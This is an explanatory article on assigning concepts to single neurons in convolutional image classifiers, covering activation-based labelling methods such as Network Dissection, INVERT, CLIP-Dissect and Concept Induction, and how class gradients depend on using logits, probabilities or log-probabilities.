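# Assigning concepts to single neurons in convolutional networks with activations and class gradients

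## Neurons, concepts and class confidence in a convolutional network

Assigning a concept to a neuron means stating in words what one internal unit of a trained neural network represents, such as a wheel, stripes or grass. The practice is part of interpretability, the study of how trained networks arrive at their outputs, and much of its early work concerned convolutional networks that classify images. Some methods combine measurements of which images activate a neuron and how the network's confidence in a class such as "car" changes with the neuron's activation.

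According to the Stanford lecture *Image Classification with CNNs* (Li, Adeli and colleagues, 2025), convolutional networks dominated computer vision from about 2012 to 2020. Transformers have since replaced them in most vision tasks.

### From pixels to class scores

The course notes *Convolutional Neural Networks (CNNs / ConvNets)* describe a small classifier for CIFAR-10, a collection of colour photographs in ten categories. Each photograph enters the network as a block of 32 × 32 × 3 numbers, with one value each for red, green and blue at every pixel.

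The first layer slides filters over this block. A filter is a small block of weights, for instance 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights, plus a constant called the bias. At each position, the network multiplies the 75 weights by the 75 pixel values beneath them, sums the products and adds the bias. The resulting number tends to be large where the image patch resembles the pattern in the weights. Sliding the filter over the whole image gives a grid of these numbers, called an activation map. A border of zeros two pixels wide around the image keeps the map at 32 × 32; without it, the map shrinks to 28 × 28. With the border, twelve filters produce twelve maps, stacked into a 32 × 32 × 12 block. Each map is called a channel.

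The ReLU (rectified linear unit) then replaces every negative number with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. Pooling shrinks the maps, commonly by keeping only the largest value in each 2 × 2 square, so that 16 × 16 × 12 numbers remain. The final layer is fully connected, meaning that each of its ten outputs is a weighted sum of all 3,072 numbers. These outputs are the logits, the network's raw scores for the ten classes.

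Larger classifiers repeat the convolution, ReLU and pooling steps many times. VGG-16, which appears often in this literature, has 13 convolutional layers and three fully connected layers. A filter in a later layer covers a small area of the previous layer's output but uses all its channels, so it can combine simple patterns into more complex ones. First-layer filters often pick out oriented edges and opposing colours, while deeper ones tend to respond to larger structures such as eyes or letters, as Li and colleagues describe.

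Training adjusts all the weights in small steps until the class scores agree with the labels of the training images. These labels name classes but don't specify what each channel should detect. *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (Bau, Zhu and colleagues, 2020) examines a VGG-16 network that sorts photographs into 365 kinds of scene. One channel in the network's last convolutional layer activates much more strongly on airplanes than on other things, although the training labels included "airfield" and "runway" but not "airplane". Findings like this are why people look for concepts inside such networks.

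### Logits and probabilities

A logit can be any number, positive or negative, and means little without the logits of the other classes. The softmax function turns the whole set into probabilities. It raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each logit and divides each result by their sum:

probability of class c = e^(logit of c) ÷ sum of e^(logit of k) over all classes k

If the three classes car, truck and bird have logits 3, 2 and 0, the exponentials are 20.1, 7.4 and 1, which sum to 28.5. Dividing each exponential by this sum gives probabilities of 0.705, 0.259 and 0.035.

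"Class confidence" can mean the logit, the probability or the logarithm of the probability, and the choice matters. Adding 1 to all three logits in the example raises the car logit from 3 to 4 but leaves every probability unchanged, because each exponential grows by the same factor. If only the truck logit changes, falling from 2 to 0, the car logit stays the same but the car probability rises from 0.705 to 0.909. A neuron can therefore increase confidence in a class by one measure and have no effect on it by another. The log-probability equals the logit minus the logarithm of the sum of the exponentials of all the logits, so it also depends on the other classes.

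### The gradient as a rate of change

The gradient of the car logit with respect to a neuron's activation is the rate at which the logit changes as the activation changes. If raising the activation by 0.01 raises the logit by 0.03, the gradient is 3. A very small increase in activation raises the logit if the gradient is positive, lowers it if the gradient is negative, and leaves it unchanged if the gradient is zero.

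Most neurons affect the logits through later layers, and the rates of change multiply along the way. Suppose an activation a feeds a later neuron with output b = ReLU(2a − 1), and b enters the car logit with weight 1.5. At a = 2, the later neuron outputs 3. Each further unit of a adds 2 to b, and each unit of b adds 1.5 to the logit, so the gradient of the logit with respect to a is 2 × 1.5 = 3. On another image, with the same weights, a might be only 0.2. 2a − 1 is then negative, so the ReLU outputs zero, a small change in a has no effect, and the gradient is 0.

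The example also shows that a gradient can be inaccurate for large changes. At a = 2, the gradient is 3, and multiplying the two predicts that switching the neuron off would lower the car logit by 6. The logit actually falls by 4.5, because the ReLU's output reaches zero before a does.

Backpropagation computes these rates for the whole network in one backward pass. It starts from the chosen output and works back layer by layer, multiplying the local rates and adding up the results wherever an activation reaches the output by several routes. During training the chosen output is the loss, a number that measures the network's error. To study the car class, one uses the car logit or the car probability instead. Nudging each neuron in turn and running the network again would take 512 extra runs per image for the 512 channels of VGG-16's last convolutional layer. *Choose Your Neuron* (2018) uses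 a single backward pass to get the importance of every neuron for a class on one image, averaging the gradients of each convolutional channel over its positions.

### Why a neuron is a whole channel

A neuron is easy to define in a fully connected layer. It takes a weighted sum of its inputs, applies the ReLU and outputs one number. In *Neuron Interpretation*, Feucht and Bau (2024) give an example with weights 0.34, −0.02 and 1.01 and inputs 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6, which yield an activation of 0.666.

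Authors disagree about what counts as a neuron in a convolutional layer. Some call every cell of an activation map a neuron. The first layer of the network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest has 96 maps of 55 × 55 cells, which the course notes count as 290,400 neurons. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (2018) also uses the word only for single cells, and calls a whole map a channel. Feucht and Bau note the disagreement and follow most of the papers they discuss, where a neuron is a filter together with its entire map. The survey *From Neural Activations to Concepts* (Lee, Lanza and Wermter, 2023) likewise counts a filter as a neuron in the broader sense. In this usage, a neuron is one channel of a convolutional layer, with all its spatial positions, or one unit of a fully connected layer.

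The reason is that all the cells in a map share the same weights. With one filter per map, the first layer needs 34,944 parameters, whereas it would need 105,705,600 if each of those 290,400 cells had its own weights. The designers assume that a pattern worth detecting at one place in an image is worth detecting at another, which suits most photographs. It suits centred portraits less well, since eyes and hair have fixed places in them, and some networks drop the sharing for such images. With sharing, all 3,025 cells of a map perform the same calculation on different patches. A filter that responds to wheels does so at both the lower left and the lower right, so labelling the cells one by one would give the same answer thousands of times.

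Treating the activation map as a single unit leaves out where in the picture the detector fired. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* gives the example of a floppy-ear detector that helps a network recognise a Labrador. Knowing where the detector fired is more informative than knowing only that it fired. Methods that need one number per image have to condense the map. Bykov, Müller and Höhne (2023), in *Mark My Words*, take its average, whereas Bau and colleagues use its peak when they test their airplane channel as a classifier. One small wheel in a large picture can produce a high peak but a low average.

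The gradient can also vary with position, because the filter is the same everywhere but the weights that follow it need not be. In the small CIFAR-10 network, the final layer has 256 weights from each channel to the car logit, one for each cell of the 16 × 16 map. A wheel at the bottom of the picture could raise the car score while the same response at the top lowers it, and an average over positions would hide this. Networks that average each channel just before a single final layer, such as ResNet-18, have only one weight per channel and class at that point.

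### Responding to wheels and using the response

"This neuron has learned wheels" contains two claims. The neuron responds to wheels, and the network uses that response for some of its classes.

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, separate the two formally by cutting the network at the neuron's layer. In simplified notation, the output for an image x is

f(x) = g(a(x), r(x))

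where a(x) is the activation of the neuron in question, r(x) holds the activations of all other neurons in the layer, and g stands for the layers that follow. What the neuron responds to is a matter of the function from x to a(x). Its use is a matter of the function from z to g(z, r(x)), in which an experimenter sets the activation to some value z and leaves the other neurons as the image made them. Oikarinen and colleagues treat these as different problems that may call for different methods, and hold that an ideal explanation would describe both functions, possibly in different words. The term r(x) matters here. The effect of a neuron on the output depends on what its neighbours are doing, so there may be no single answer that covers all images.

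A neuron can respond to part of an object without affecting the network's confidence in that object's class. For example, a neuron in the last hidden layer of a classifier might respond to wheels but have zero weight to every class logit. A neuron can also raise the network's confidence in a class while responding to something that isn't part of the object. Another neuron in the same layer might respond to asphalt and have a weight of 2 to the car logit. If most cars in the training photographs stood on roads, that positive weight would have helped the network classify them.

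| Image | Activation of wheel neuron | Activation of asphalt neuron | Amount the two add to the car logit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car on a road | 4 | 3 | 6 |
| Car on grass | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Empty road | 0 | 3 | 6 |

Removing this neuron would change no prediction, although its activations show that it detects wheels cleanly. A researcher who looked only at the activations might wrongly suppose that the network recognises cars by their wheels. Removing the neuron would also change no prediction if its weights were nonzero but equal for all classes, because it would then raise every logit by the same amount and the softmax would cancel its effect on the probabilities.

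A researcher who looked only at gradients could just as easily make the opposite mistake. The asphalt neuron has a consistent positive effect on the car score, so the researcher might think it detects part of a car. Ordinary car photographs would seem to confirm this, because wheels and asphalt appear in them together. The researcher would need a photograph of a car on grass, or of a road without cars, to tell which of the two the neuron detects.

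Trained networks contain neurons like the asphalt one. *DORA* (2022) identifies seven in the average-pooling layer of a ResNet-18 that respond to Chinese watermarks, which website owners had printed over photographs in the training data. The network often gave high scores to "carton", "apron", "monitor" and "broom" when shown artificial images generated to activate these neurons strongly. Such images also activate other neurons, so the test does not isolate the effect of any one of the seven. But images generated to maximise some of the class logits showed similar Chinese patterns, which is good evidence of a link between the watermarks and those classes.

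### What such claims are for

A classifier that relies on watermarks has learned a shortcut, which is a feature that accompanies the right answer in the training images but is unrelated to it elsewhere. Test accuracy will not reveal a shortcut if the test images contain it too. Bykov and colleagues therefore pasted random characters onto 998 ImageNet photographs and checked which outputs of 20 pretrained networks distinguished the marked copies from the originals. Nearly all the networks had class logits sensitive to Chinese characters. In GoogLeNet, up to 285 of the 1,000 classes were susceptible.

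Knowing which neurons respond to the unwanted feature also offers a way to correct the error. In the same study, the researchers ranked the neurons just before the output layer of a DenseNet-161 by their sensitivity to Chinese watermarks, left out the most sensitive ones and trained a new final layer on a different set of photographs. Leaving out 0.5 per cent of the neurons considerably reduced the new classifier's dependence on watermarks, and leaving out as many as 10 per cent did not noticeably harm its accuracy. Because the final layer was trained afresh, the researchers needed to know only which neurons responded to watermarks, not how the old layer had used them.

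Checking a trained model requires knowing both which concepts its neurons respond to and how much each class relies on those neurons. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) examines whether a VGG network that classifies skin lesions has learned the signs that dermatologists look for. Some neurons matched medical signs of melanoma, such as a blue-white veil or irregular streaks. Others matched a measurement scale bar, a blue band-aid and reddened skin. Later layers gave weight to these other neurons, which would otherwise have been harmless. The network used the band-aid and red-skin neurons strongly for the class "other", and the scale-bar neuron slightly more for "melanoma" than for other classes, so a ruler in the photograph could count as evidence of cancer.

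## Selectivity: naming what a neuron responds to

Activations alone are enough to label a neuron. Researchers run a set of probing images through the network, record how strongly each one activates the neuron, and look for the concept whose presence best matches those activations. Selectivity is how much more strongly the neuron responds to images with the concept than to images without it, so a better match means higher selectivity. Methods differ mainly in where the candidate concepts come from and how they score the match.

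### Network Dissection

In *Network Dissection*, Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) compared activation maps with human annotations. They merged several collections of annotated photographs into a dataset called Broden, whose 1,197 concepts range from colours and textures to object parts, objects and whole scenes. Broden has pixel-level masks for most concepts, but its texture and scene labels apply to whole images.

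The procedure treats a neuron as a segmentation model that produces masks like these. The researchers run every Broden image through the network and collect the neuron's activation maps. They set a threshold that only the highest 0.5 per cent of values across all these maps exceed, and they do this separately for each neuron because some neurons produce much larger values than others. An activation map in a late layer is far coarser than the photograph, so they enlarge it to the size of the annotated mask, filling in the new pixels with weighted averages of the nearest cells. The enlarged map's pixels that reach the threshold make up the neuron's own mask.

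The researchers then compare this mask with the masks of each concept in turn, using a score called intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = pixels in both masks ÷ pixels in at least one of the two masks

Intersection over union (IoU) is the total intersection of the two masks over the whole dataset, divided by their total union. A score of 1 means the masks coincide everywhere, and 0 means they never overlap. The concept with the highest IoU becomes the neuron's label, and the neuron counts as a detector for that concept if the IoU exceeds 0.04.

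Suppose a dataset has 1,000 images of 100 × 100 pixels, or 10 million pixels in total. The neuron's mask then covers about 50,000 of them. The scores for three concepts might look like this:

| Concept | Pixels in the concept's masks | Pixels shared with the neuron's mask | Pixels in at least one mask | IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wheel | 40,000 | 15,000 | 75,000 | 0.20 |
| Car | 300,000 | 35,000 | 315,000 | 0.11 |
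| Road | 900,000 | 12,000 | 938,000 | 0.01 |

The neuron gets the label "wheel", although more than twice as many of its active pixels lie on cars as on wheels. The car masks also include doors, roofs and windows, where the neuron is inactive, and these pixels enlarge the union.

The fixed threshold also disadvantages large concepts. Even if all 50,000 of the neuron's pixels lay on roads, its IoU for "road" would be only 50,000 ÷ 900,000, or about 0.06. In this example, no neuron could qualify as a detector for a concept that fills more than an eighth of all pixels.

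A cut-off of 0.04 is well above chance for any single concept, since a mask of the same size scattered at random would on average score below 0.005. But the label is the best of more than a thousand candidates, and some will score well by luck. Bau and colleagues found that moving the cut-off changed the number of detectors in each network but not the ranking of the networks.

They also asked people to judge the labels. Raters saw the image patches that most strongly activated a neuron in AlexNet, an early convolutional network, and decided whether a given phrase described most of them. Among neurons that people could interpret, raters accepted 37 per cent of the automatic labels in the first convolutional layer and 71 per cent in the fifth and last. For descriptions written by people, the figures were 82 and 91 per cent. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou,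 Bau and colleagues, 2017) sorted the same neurons by type and found that 36 of the 57 interpretable neurons in the first layer detected colours, while 114 of the 194 in the fifth detected objects.

The label also depends on which concepts Broden includes. The algorithm labelled one AlexNet neuron "crosswalk", while people described it as detecting horizontal lines. If Broden has no entry for the pattern that activates a neuron, the neuron either scores poorly or gets the name of something that resembles the pattern.

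### Formulas, rankings and image-text models

A single concept can be too narrow to describe what a neuron responds to. Broden lists tennis courts, pitches and baseball fields separately, so a neuron that responds to sports fields in general has no good label. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (Mu and Andreas, 2020) keeps the masks and the IoU score but allows formulas that join concepts with AND, OR and NOT. For example, the mask for "(water OR river) AND NOT blue" contains every pixel of water or river except the blue ones.

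There are too many formulas to try them all, so Mu and Andreas used beam search, which keeps the ten best formulas found so far, extends them with further concepts and again keeps the best ten. They applied it to the 512 neurons in the last convolutional layer of a ResNet-18 that classifies scenes. The mean IoU rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten concepts. Neuron 106 had the label "bullring", with an IoU of 0.05. Its ten-concept formula includes pitches, volleyball courts, tennis courts and baseball fields but excludes football fields, and raises the IoU to 0.17.

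A longer formula can also point to a concept that is missing from the dataset. One neuron's formula was "cradle OR autobus OR fire escape", which makes sense once a person notices that all three have vertical rails. Other formulas join unrelated concepts, so those neurons may be polysemantic.

Beam search may discard a concept early that would have been part of the best formula, so *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) proposes an exact search. Because of the threshold, the formula also describes only the neuron's highest activations, and weaker ones may have a different cause. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, therefore divide the activations into several ranges and look for a formula for each.

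Masks take a lot of work to make because someone has to outline every object. *Labeling Neural Representations with Inverse Recognition* (Bykov, Kopf et al., 2023) introduced INVERT, a method that needs only labels for whether each image contains a concept. It usually averages each activation map to one number per image. It then pairs every image that has the concept with every image that lacks it, and counts the share of pairs in which the image with the concept activates the neuron more strongly. This share is the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). If two images of wheels give activations of 5 and 2, and three images without wheels give 3, 1 and 0, the wheel image has the higher activation in five of the six pairs, so the AUC is 0.83. A neuron unrelated to wheels would have an AUC of about 0.5.

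The AUC is equivalent to the Mann–Whitney U test statistic, so each label comes with a p-value. The p-value is the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the concept had no bearing on the neuron's activation. INVERT can also combine concepts into formulas.

Labels with high AUC scores tend to be narrow. For neuron 88 in the average-pooling layer of another ResNet-18, Bykov and colleagues obtained "recreational vehicle OR trailer truck OR garbage truck", which had an AUC of 0.96 but fit only 0.3 per cent of the probing images. When they required the label to fit at least 1 per cent of images, they got a broader formula about motor vehicles and public transport, and the AUC fell to 0.82. The choice between the two labels depends on whether one prefers a precise description of part of the neuron's behaviour or a rougher description of more of it.

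Like Network Dissection, INVERT can only use concepts that are labeled in its dataset. With ImageNet photographs and class names, it labeled neuron 154 in this layer "African chameleon". Bykov and colleagues then added 50 photographs with Chinese watermarks and 50 with Latin ones, and labeled each group separately. The neuron's label changed to "Chinese text", with an AUC of 0.99, although the network was the same. A researcher who had not already suspected watermarks would have kept the first label.

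Oikarinen and Weng (2022), in *CLIP-Dissect*, removed the need for annotated images. They used CLIP, a model trained on pairs of images and captions to give matching images and texts similar numerical representations. Their method has three steps:

1. CLIP scores how well each probing image matches each word in a list, by default the 20,000 most common English words.
2. The network under study processes the same images, and the researchers average the neuron's activation map for each image.
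3. A similarity function compares the neuron's activations with the scores of each word across all the images, and the best-matching word becomes the label.

The quality of the labels depends heavily on the similarity function. Cosine similarity, which measures how closely two lists of numbers point in the same direction, worked poorly, probably because it gives too much weight to images that barely activate the neuron. The best function tested favours words that fit the most strongly activating images and penalises words that fit almost any image. The method labelled all neurons in five layers of a ResNet-50 in four minutes. Among 500 randomly chosen neurons, the label was a good match for 65.5 per cent on average.

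Anyone can add a word to the list without collecting new annotations. But the labels inherit CLIP's errors, and Oikarinen and Weng note that the method sometimes gives a neuron a higher-level concept than it should.

### Concept Induction

*Understanding CNN Hidden Neuron Activations Using Structured Background Knowledge and Deductive Reasoning* (Dalal, Sarker and colleagues, 2023) uses a hierarchy of about two million Wikipedia categories, which, unlike a word list, records how its entries are related. Its method, Concept Induction, comes from formal logic. Given positive examples, negative examples and background knowledge, the method searches for a logical description that fits all the positives and none of the negatives, or comes as close as possible.

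The researchers trained a ResNet50V2 network to sort photographs from ADE20K, a collection with detailed object annotations, into ten kinds of scene. They studied the 64 neurons of a fully connected layer near the output. For each neuron, they ran 1,370 photographs through the network and noted the highest activation. Photographs that reached at least 80 per cent of this maximum formed the positive set and those at or below 20 per cent the negative set, with the rest left out. They then linked each photograph to the hierarchy by matching the names of its annotated objects to Wikipedia categories with the same spelling. The network did not receive these annotations.

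A program called ECII searched the hierarchy for the category, or combination of categories, that best separated the two sets. Neuron 1 had a maximum activation of 10.90, so its positive set contained photographs that reached 8.72 and its negative set contained those at or below 2.18. The best description ECII found for this neuron was "crosswalk".

ECII ranks each description by the share of photographs it sorts correctly across the two sets. This score was above 0.96 for every active neuron, but it's a weak test. Few photographs activate a neuron close to its maximum, so the negative set is much larger than the positive set. With 10 positives and 990 negatives, a description that fits no photograph would still score 0.99.

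Dalal and colleagues therefore treated each label as a hypothesis and tested it on new images. They searched Google Images for the label, downloaded up to 200 results and ran 80 per cent of them through the network. If at least 80 per cent of these activated the neuron, they counted the label as confirmed. For "crosswalk", 165 of 186 images (88.7 per cent) activated neuron 1. Other labels failed completely. None of the 87 new images for "paper towels, jar" activated its neuron, although ECII had given the label a score of 0.999.

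The remaining 20 per cent of the images were used in a Mann–Whitney test of whether the neuron responds more strongly to its own concept than to images found with the other labels. Of the 47 crosswalk images in this set, 43 activated neuron 1. The median activation was 4.13 for crosswalks and 0 for the other images. Many of the crosswalk images that did not activate the neuron were computer-generated, and one showed mostly sky and a road sign. Images from a search engine provide an independent test, but they don't always show what was searched for.

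"Activated" must mean any activation above zero in these results. The 2023 preprint sets the threshold at 80 per cent of the neuron's maximum, but if 43 of the 47 images had reached that threshold of 8.72, the average over all 47 would be at least 7.98. The reported average is 4.17. *Toward a Neurosymbolic Understanding of Hidden Neuron Activations* (Dalal, Rayan and colleagues, 2026), a later and fuller account, lists the same percentages under a threshold of zero, which is a much more lenient test than the preprint describes.

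On ADE20K, 20 of the 64 neurons passed the 80 per cent threshold, and 19 of those showed a significant difference in the Mann–Whitney test. Another 14 did not activate on any photograph. In *A Case Study on Concept Induction for Neuron-Level Interpretability in CNN*, Sen Sarma, Akkamahadevi and Hitzler (2025) repeated the procedure on SUN2012, another collection of annotated scenes, with an InceptionV3 network and up to 100 new images per label. They found that 32 of 64 neurons passed the threshold, and 29 of those showed a significant difference.

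Sen Sarma and colleagues compare their 32 neurons with 19 on ADE20K, but the like-for-like comparisons are 32 with 20 and 29 with 19. The studies also differed in network, photographs and some scene classes, so the increase can't be attributed to any one of these. The result shows that the procedure works on a second dataset. The individual labels are less certain, because five of the 32 neurons fell below 80 per cent on the images set aside for the statistical test. However, each label had only about 20 images, so a difference of two or three images is enough to cause this.

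### Coverage and specificity

The 80 per cent rule measures coverage, the share of images with the concept that activate the neuron. It says nothing about specificity, the share of images without the concept that leave the neuron inactive. A neuron that was active on every possible image would have perfect coverage of every concept and would pass the test under any label. (Dalal and colleagues also use the word "coverage" for ECII's score, which is a different quantity.)

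Neuron 0 in the SUN2012 study has the label "snowy mountain". It was active on 95 per cent of the new images of snowy mountains (its coverage), but also on about 53 per cent of the other images, so its specificity is only about 47 per cent. The table compares it with three other confirmed neurons from the study. The medians come from the smaller set of images used for the statistical test.

| Neuron and label | Active on images of the concept | Active on other images | Median activation, concept | Median activation, other images |
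|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, snowy mountain | 95.0% | 52.6% | 5.99 | 0.23 |
| 23, fence | 98.8% | 77.9% | 3.07 | 1.61 |
| 28, cars | 97.5% | 72.8% | 1.58 | 1.03 |
| 47, crosswalk | 81.3% | 23.4% | 3.20 | 0.00 |

The crosswalk neuron barely passes the 80 per cent threshold, but its activity is better evidence of its concept than the fence neuron's, even though the fence neuron has almost complete coverage. The fence neuron also shows a significant difference, but this means only that the two groups of images probably differ, and they can still overlap heavily. The cars neuron is one of the three that failed the statistical test.

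Neuron 0 looks more selective by its medians than by its percentages, because it responds to many images without snowy mountains, but usually very weakly. Part of the overlap may also come from the choice of comparison images. Another neuron has the label "snow, mountain", so pictures found with that search could count as "other" images for neuron 0 even though they show exactly what activates it.

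### Error margins

If most unwanted activations are weak, a higher threshold should remove them. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (Dalal, Rayan and Hitzler, 2024) measured this for the ADE20K network. Its error margin is the percentage of images without the concept that activate the neuron above a chosen level, which equals 100 per cent minus the specificity at that level. For neuron 43, labelled "central reservation", the error margin is 85 per cent for activations above zero. It falls to 58, 20 and 3 per cent for activations above 20, 40 and 60 per cent of the neuron's maximum.

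Raising the threshold also excludes genuine cases. For the crosswalk neuron in this network, a threshold of 40 per cent of the maximum activation cuts the error margin from about 28 to 1.5 per cent. But the maximum is 10.90, which puts the threshold at 4.36, and the median activation on the crosswalk test images was 4.13, so more than half of them would no longer count as detections.

Requiring several neurons to be active together also reduces the error margin. Neuron 22 was active on 99 per cent of skyscraper images and 55 per cent of other images. When the researchers required four neurons that respond to skyscrapers to be active at once, those figures fell to 81 per cent and 13 per cent.

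The error margin is the share of images without the concept that still activate the neuron above a given level, but Dalal and colleagues misinterpret it as the chance that a detection is wrong. For the neuron labelled "buffet", the margin at 20 per cent of maximum activation is 12.4 per cent, and they conclude that at most about 12.4 per cent of its detections are mistaken. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 images show a buffet and that all 20 activate the neuron above this level. About 121 of the other 980 would too, so 86 per cent of the 141 detections would be wrong. The reliability of a detection depends on how common the concept is, and for rare concepts even a small error margin can mean that most detections are false.

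The margins came from Google images, so Dalal and colleagues checked them on 1,050 ADE20K photographs, after paying people to add missing annotations. They concluded that the margins held or improved, but the full results in their 2026 article are more mixed. At 20 per cent of maximum, the margin was lower on ADE20K for 28 of 33 concepts, but it doubled to 25.8 per cent for "buffet" and rose from 6.8 to 16.4 per cent for "crosswalk". At 60 per cent of maximum, it was higher for 18 of the 33, though usually by less than one percentage point. An error margin measured on one set of images is therefore a rough guide to the margin on another.

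### What activations leave open

None of these scores depends on what happens after the neuron, so they can't show whether the network uses it. A neuron with no effect on any logit, like the wheel neuron in the earlier example, would keep its label.

Mu and Andreas came closer to testing whether the network uses the neurons by comparing their labels with its accuracy. The better a label's formula matched a neuron, the more accurate the scene classifier tended to be on images that activated the neuron, with a correlation of 0.31. This still doesn't show that the network uses these neurons, because images with clear, easily named objects may be easier to classify and would also activate neurons that detect such objects, even if the network didn't use them.

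Mu and Andreas connected neurons with classes using the weights between the last hidden layer and the logits instead of activations, as did Bykov and colleagues with INVERT. In Bykov and colleagues' ResNet-18, the three neurons with the most significant weights to "carton" include neuron 296, which detects boxes, and neuron 154, which detects Chinese text. Activations showed that neuron 154 responds to watermarks, but only the weight linked it to cartons.

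The same information would help with the SUN2012 network. Neuron 0 is labeled "snowy mountain", which is also one of the network's ten scene classes, but the neuron may not support that class. Five other confirmed neurons have the same label, and we can't tell from the published activations whether the classifier relies on all six, on one of them or on none.

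## The gradient of class confidence with respect to a neuron

A neuron's class gradient is the derivative of class confidence, the network's output for a class, with respect to the neuron's activation. It can be computed for one image or averaged over the images of a class. It can help identify which of the six "snowy mountain" neurons matter to the scene class of that name. Class confidence can be defined in several ways, and the gradient's size and even its sign can depend on the definition.

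### Four versions of the class gradient

Consider a neuron with a single activation a, in a network with logits z and softmax probabilities p. For a class c and a competing class k, the main versions are:

- the logit gradient, dz_c/da, which is the rate of change of the raw score
- the probability gradient, dp_c/da
- the log-probability gradient, d(log p_c)/da, which is the rate of change of the probability relative to its current value
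- the difference gradient, d(z_c − z_k)/da, which is the rate at which class c gains on class k.

The logit gradients and the probabilities together determine the other versions. If S is the sum of the exponentials of all logits, the log-probability is

log p_c = z_c − log S

The derivative of log S is the sum of all the logit gradients, each multiplied by e^(z_k) ÷ S, which is p_k. Therefore

d(log p_c)/da = dz_c/da − sum of p_k × dz_k/da over all classes k

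Multiplying by p_c converts the relative change into an absolute one:

dp_c/da = p_c × (dz_c/da − sum of p_k × dz_k/da over all classes k)

The sum is an average of the logit gradients that gives likely classes more weight. A neuron raises the probability of a class only if it raises that class's logit faster than this average. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (Lerma and Lucas, 2023) derives the formula for hidden neurons. *ECSEL* (2026) derives its counterpart for the input features of a classifier built from explicit equations.

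Suppose a neuron's logit gradients are 2 for car, 1.5 for truck and −1 for bird on both images in the table. On the first image, the network gives car a probability of 0.98, truck 0.015 and bird 0.005. On the second, it gives car 0.40, truck 0.35 and bird 0.25.

| Class | Logit gradient, both images | Probability gradient, first image | Probability gradient, second image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 2 | 0.022 | 0.37 |
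| Truck | 1.5 | −0.007 | 0.15 |
| Bird | −1 | −0.015 | −0.52 |

On the first image, the weighted average of the logit gradients is 0.98 × 2 + 0.015 × 1.5 − 0.005 × 1 = 1.9775. The car logit's gradient exceeds this average by 0.0225, so the probability gradient for car is 0.98 × 0.0225 = 0.022. On the second image, the average is 1.075, so the probability gradient is 0.40 × (2 − 1.075) = 0.37. This is about 17 times as large as on the first image, although the neuron affects the car logit equally on both.

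The gradient of the truck probability is negative on the first image and positive on the second. Increasing the neuron's activation always raises the truck logit, but on the first image it raises the car logit faster and car has nearly all the probability, so the truck probability falls. On the second image, the truck probability rises and the bird probability falls. The three probability gradients for each image sum to zero because the probabilities always sum to 1.

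### Confident predictions

The first image shows an effect called softmax saturation. Rearranging the formula makes the cause visible:

dp_c/da = p_c × sum of p_k × (dz_c/da − dz_k/da) over all other classes k

The probabilities of the other classes sum to 1 − p_c, so the probability gradient can't be larger than p_c × (1 − p_c) times the largest difference between the logit gradient of class c and that of another class. The product p_c × (1 − p_c) is 0.25 when p_c is 0.5, but only 0.02 when p_c is 0.98. A neuron can therefore have a small probability gradient just because p_c is close to 1.

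In an extreme example from *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (Cai, 2025), a ResNet-18 classified a photograph as an axolotl, a kind of salamander, with a probability above 1 − 10^−15. Grad-CAM weights a layer's activation maps by their gradients to make a heatmap of the image regions behind a prediction. Its heatmap highlighted the axolotl when the gradients came from the logit, but not when they came from the probability. At that confidence, even a difference of 100 between two logit gradients would produce a probability gradient below 10^−13.

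Log-probabilities solve only part of the problem. Their gradients lack the factor p_c, so they show effects on unlikely classes that are hard to see in probability gradients. On the first image in the table, the gradient for bird is −2.98 with log-probabilities and −0.015 with probabilities. But the log-probability gradient for the predicted class still shrinks towards zero as p_c approaches 1. For car, it is 0.0225 on the first image and 0.925 on the second.

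Saturation matters less for comparing neurons on a single image, because it scales all their probability gradients by the same factor. This probably explains why Lerma and Lucas, in preliminary tests on an example image, saw barely any difference between Grad-CAM heatmaps from probabilities and from log-probabilities. The two sets of gradients differ only by the factor p_c, which disappears when the heatmap is rescaled for display. They did see a difference with a method that combines gradients from a series of modified images, across which p_c varies.

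An average over a class also combines images with different probabilities. Suppose nine car photographs resemble the first image in the table and one resembles the second. The average probability gradient for car is 0.057, and the single uncertain photograph contributes about 65 per cent of it. The average logit gradient is 2, and all ten photographs contribute equally. A class gradient based on probabilities therefore mostly describes the images on which the network is unsure. It may be useful for studying borderline cases, but it poorly summarises how the network recognises typical cars.

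Lerma and Lucas nevertheless favour probabilities in general. Their main argument is that networks learn by reducing the cross-entropy loss, which for a single image is minus the log-probability of the correct class. The gradient of that probability captures a neuron's whole effect on the loss, whereas with logits one would need the gradients for every class. They make an exception for methods prone to vanishing gradients, such as Grad-CAM, because these methods may do better with logits.

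### Competing classes

A logit gradient doesn't saturate in the softmax, but it ignores the other classes. A neuron with the same positive weight to every logit has no effect on the probabilities, yet its logit gradient is positive for every class, so it appears to support them all. *Not Just a Black Box* (2016) proposes subtracting the neuron's average weight over all classes from each of its weights. This leaves the probabilities unchanged and gives such a neuron a score of zero.

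The same freedom affects neurons that do influence the probabilities. Oh and Noh (2025), in *Beyond Softmax*, take a network that averages each channel just before a single final layer and add the same number to all of one channel's weights. If the neuron in the example feeds the logits directly, adding 3 turns its weights of 2, 1.5 and −1 into 5, 4.5 and 2. Subtracting 3 turns them into −1, −1.5 and −4, so the neuron appears to count against cars. All three versions of the network give identical probabilities for every image.

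Lerma and Lucas likewise conclude that two separately trained networks may give the same probabilities while their logit gradients differ widely. Large offsets in the last layer are probably rare, though, unless someone creates them deliberately. The derivative of the cross-entropy loss with respect to each logit is the class's probability, minus 1 if the class is correct. These derivatives sum to zero over the classes, so plain gradient descent on this loss never changes the sum of a neuron's weights to the logits. The average weight therefore keeps its random starting value, which is usually close to zero when there are many classes.

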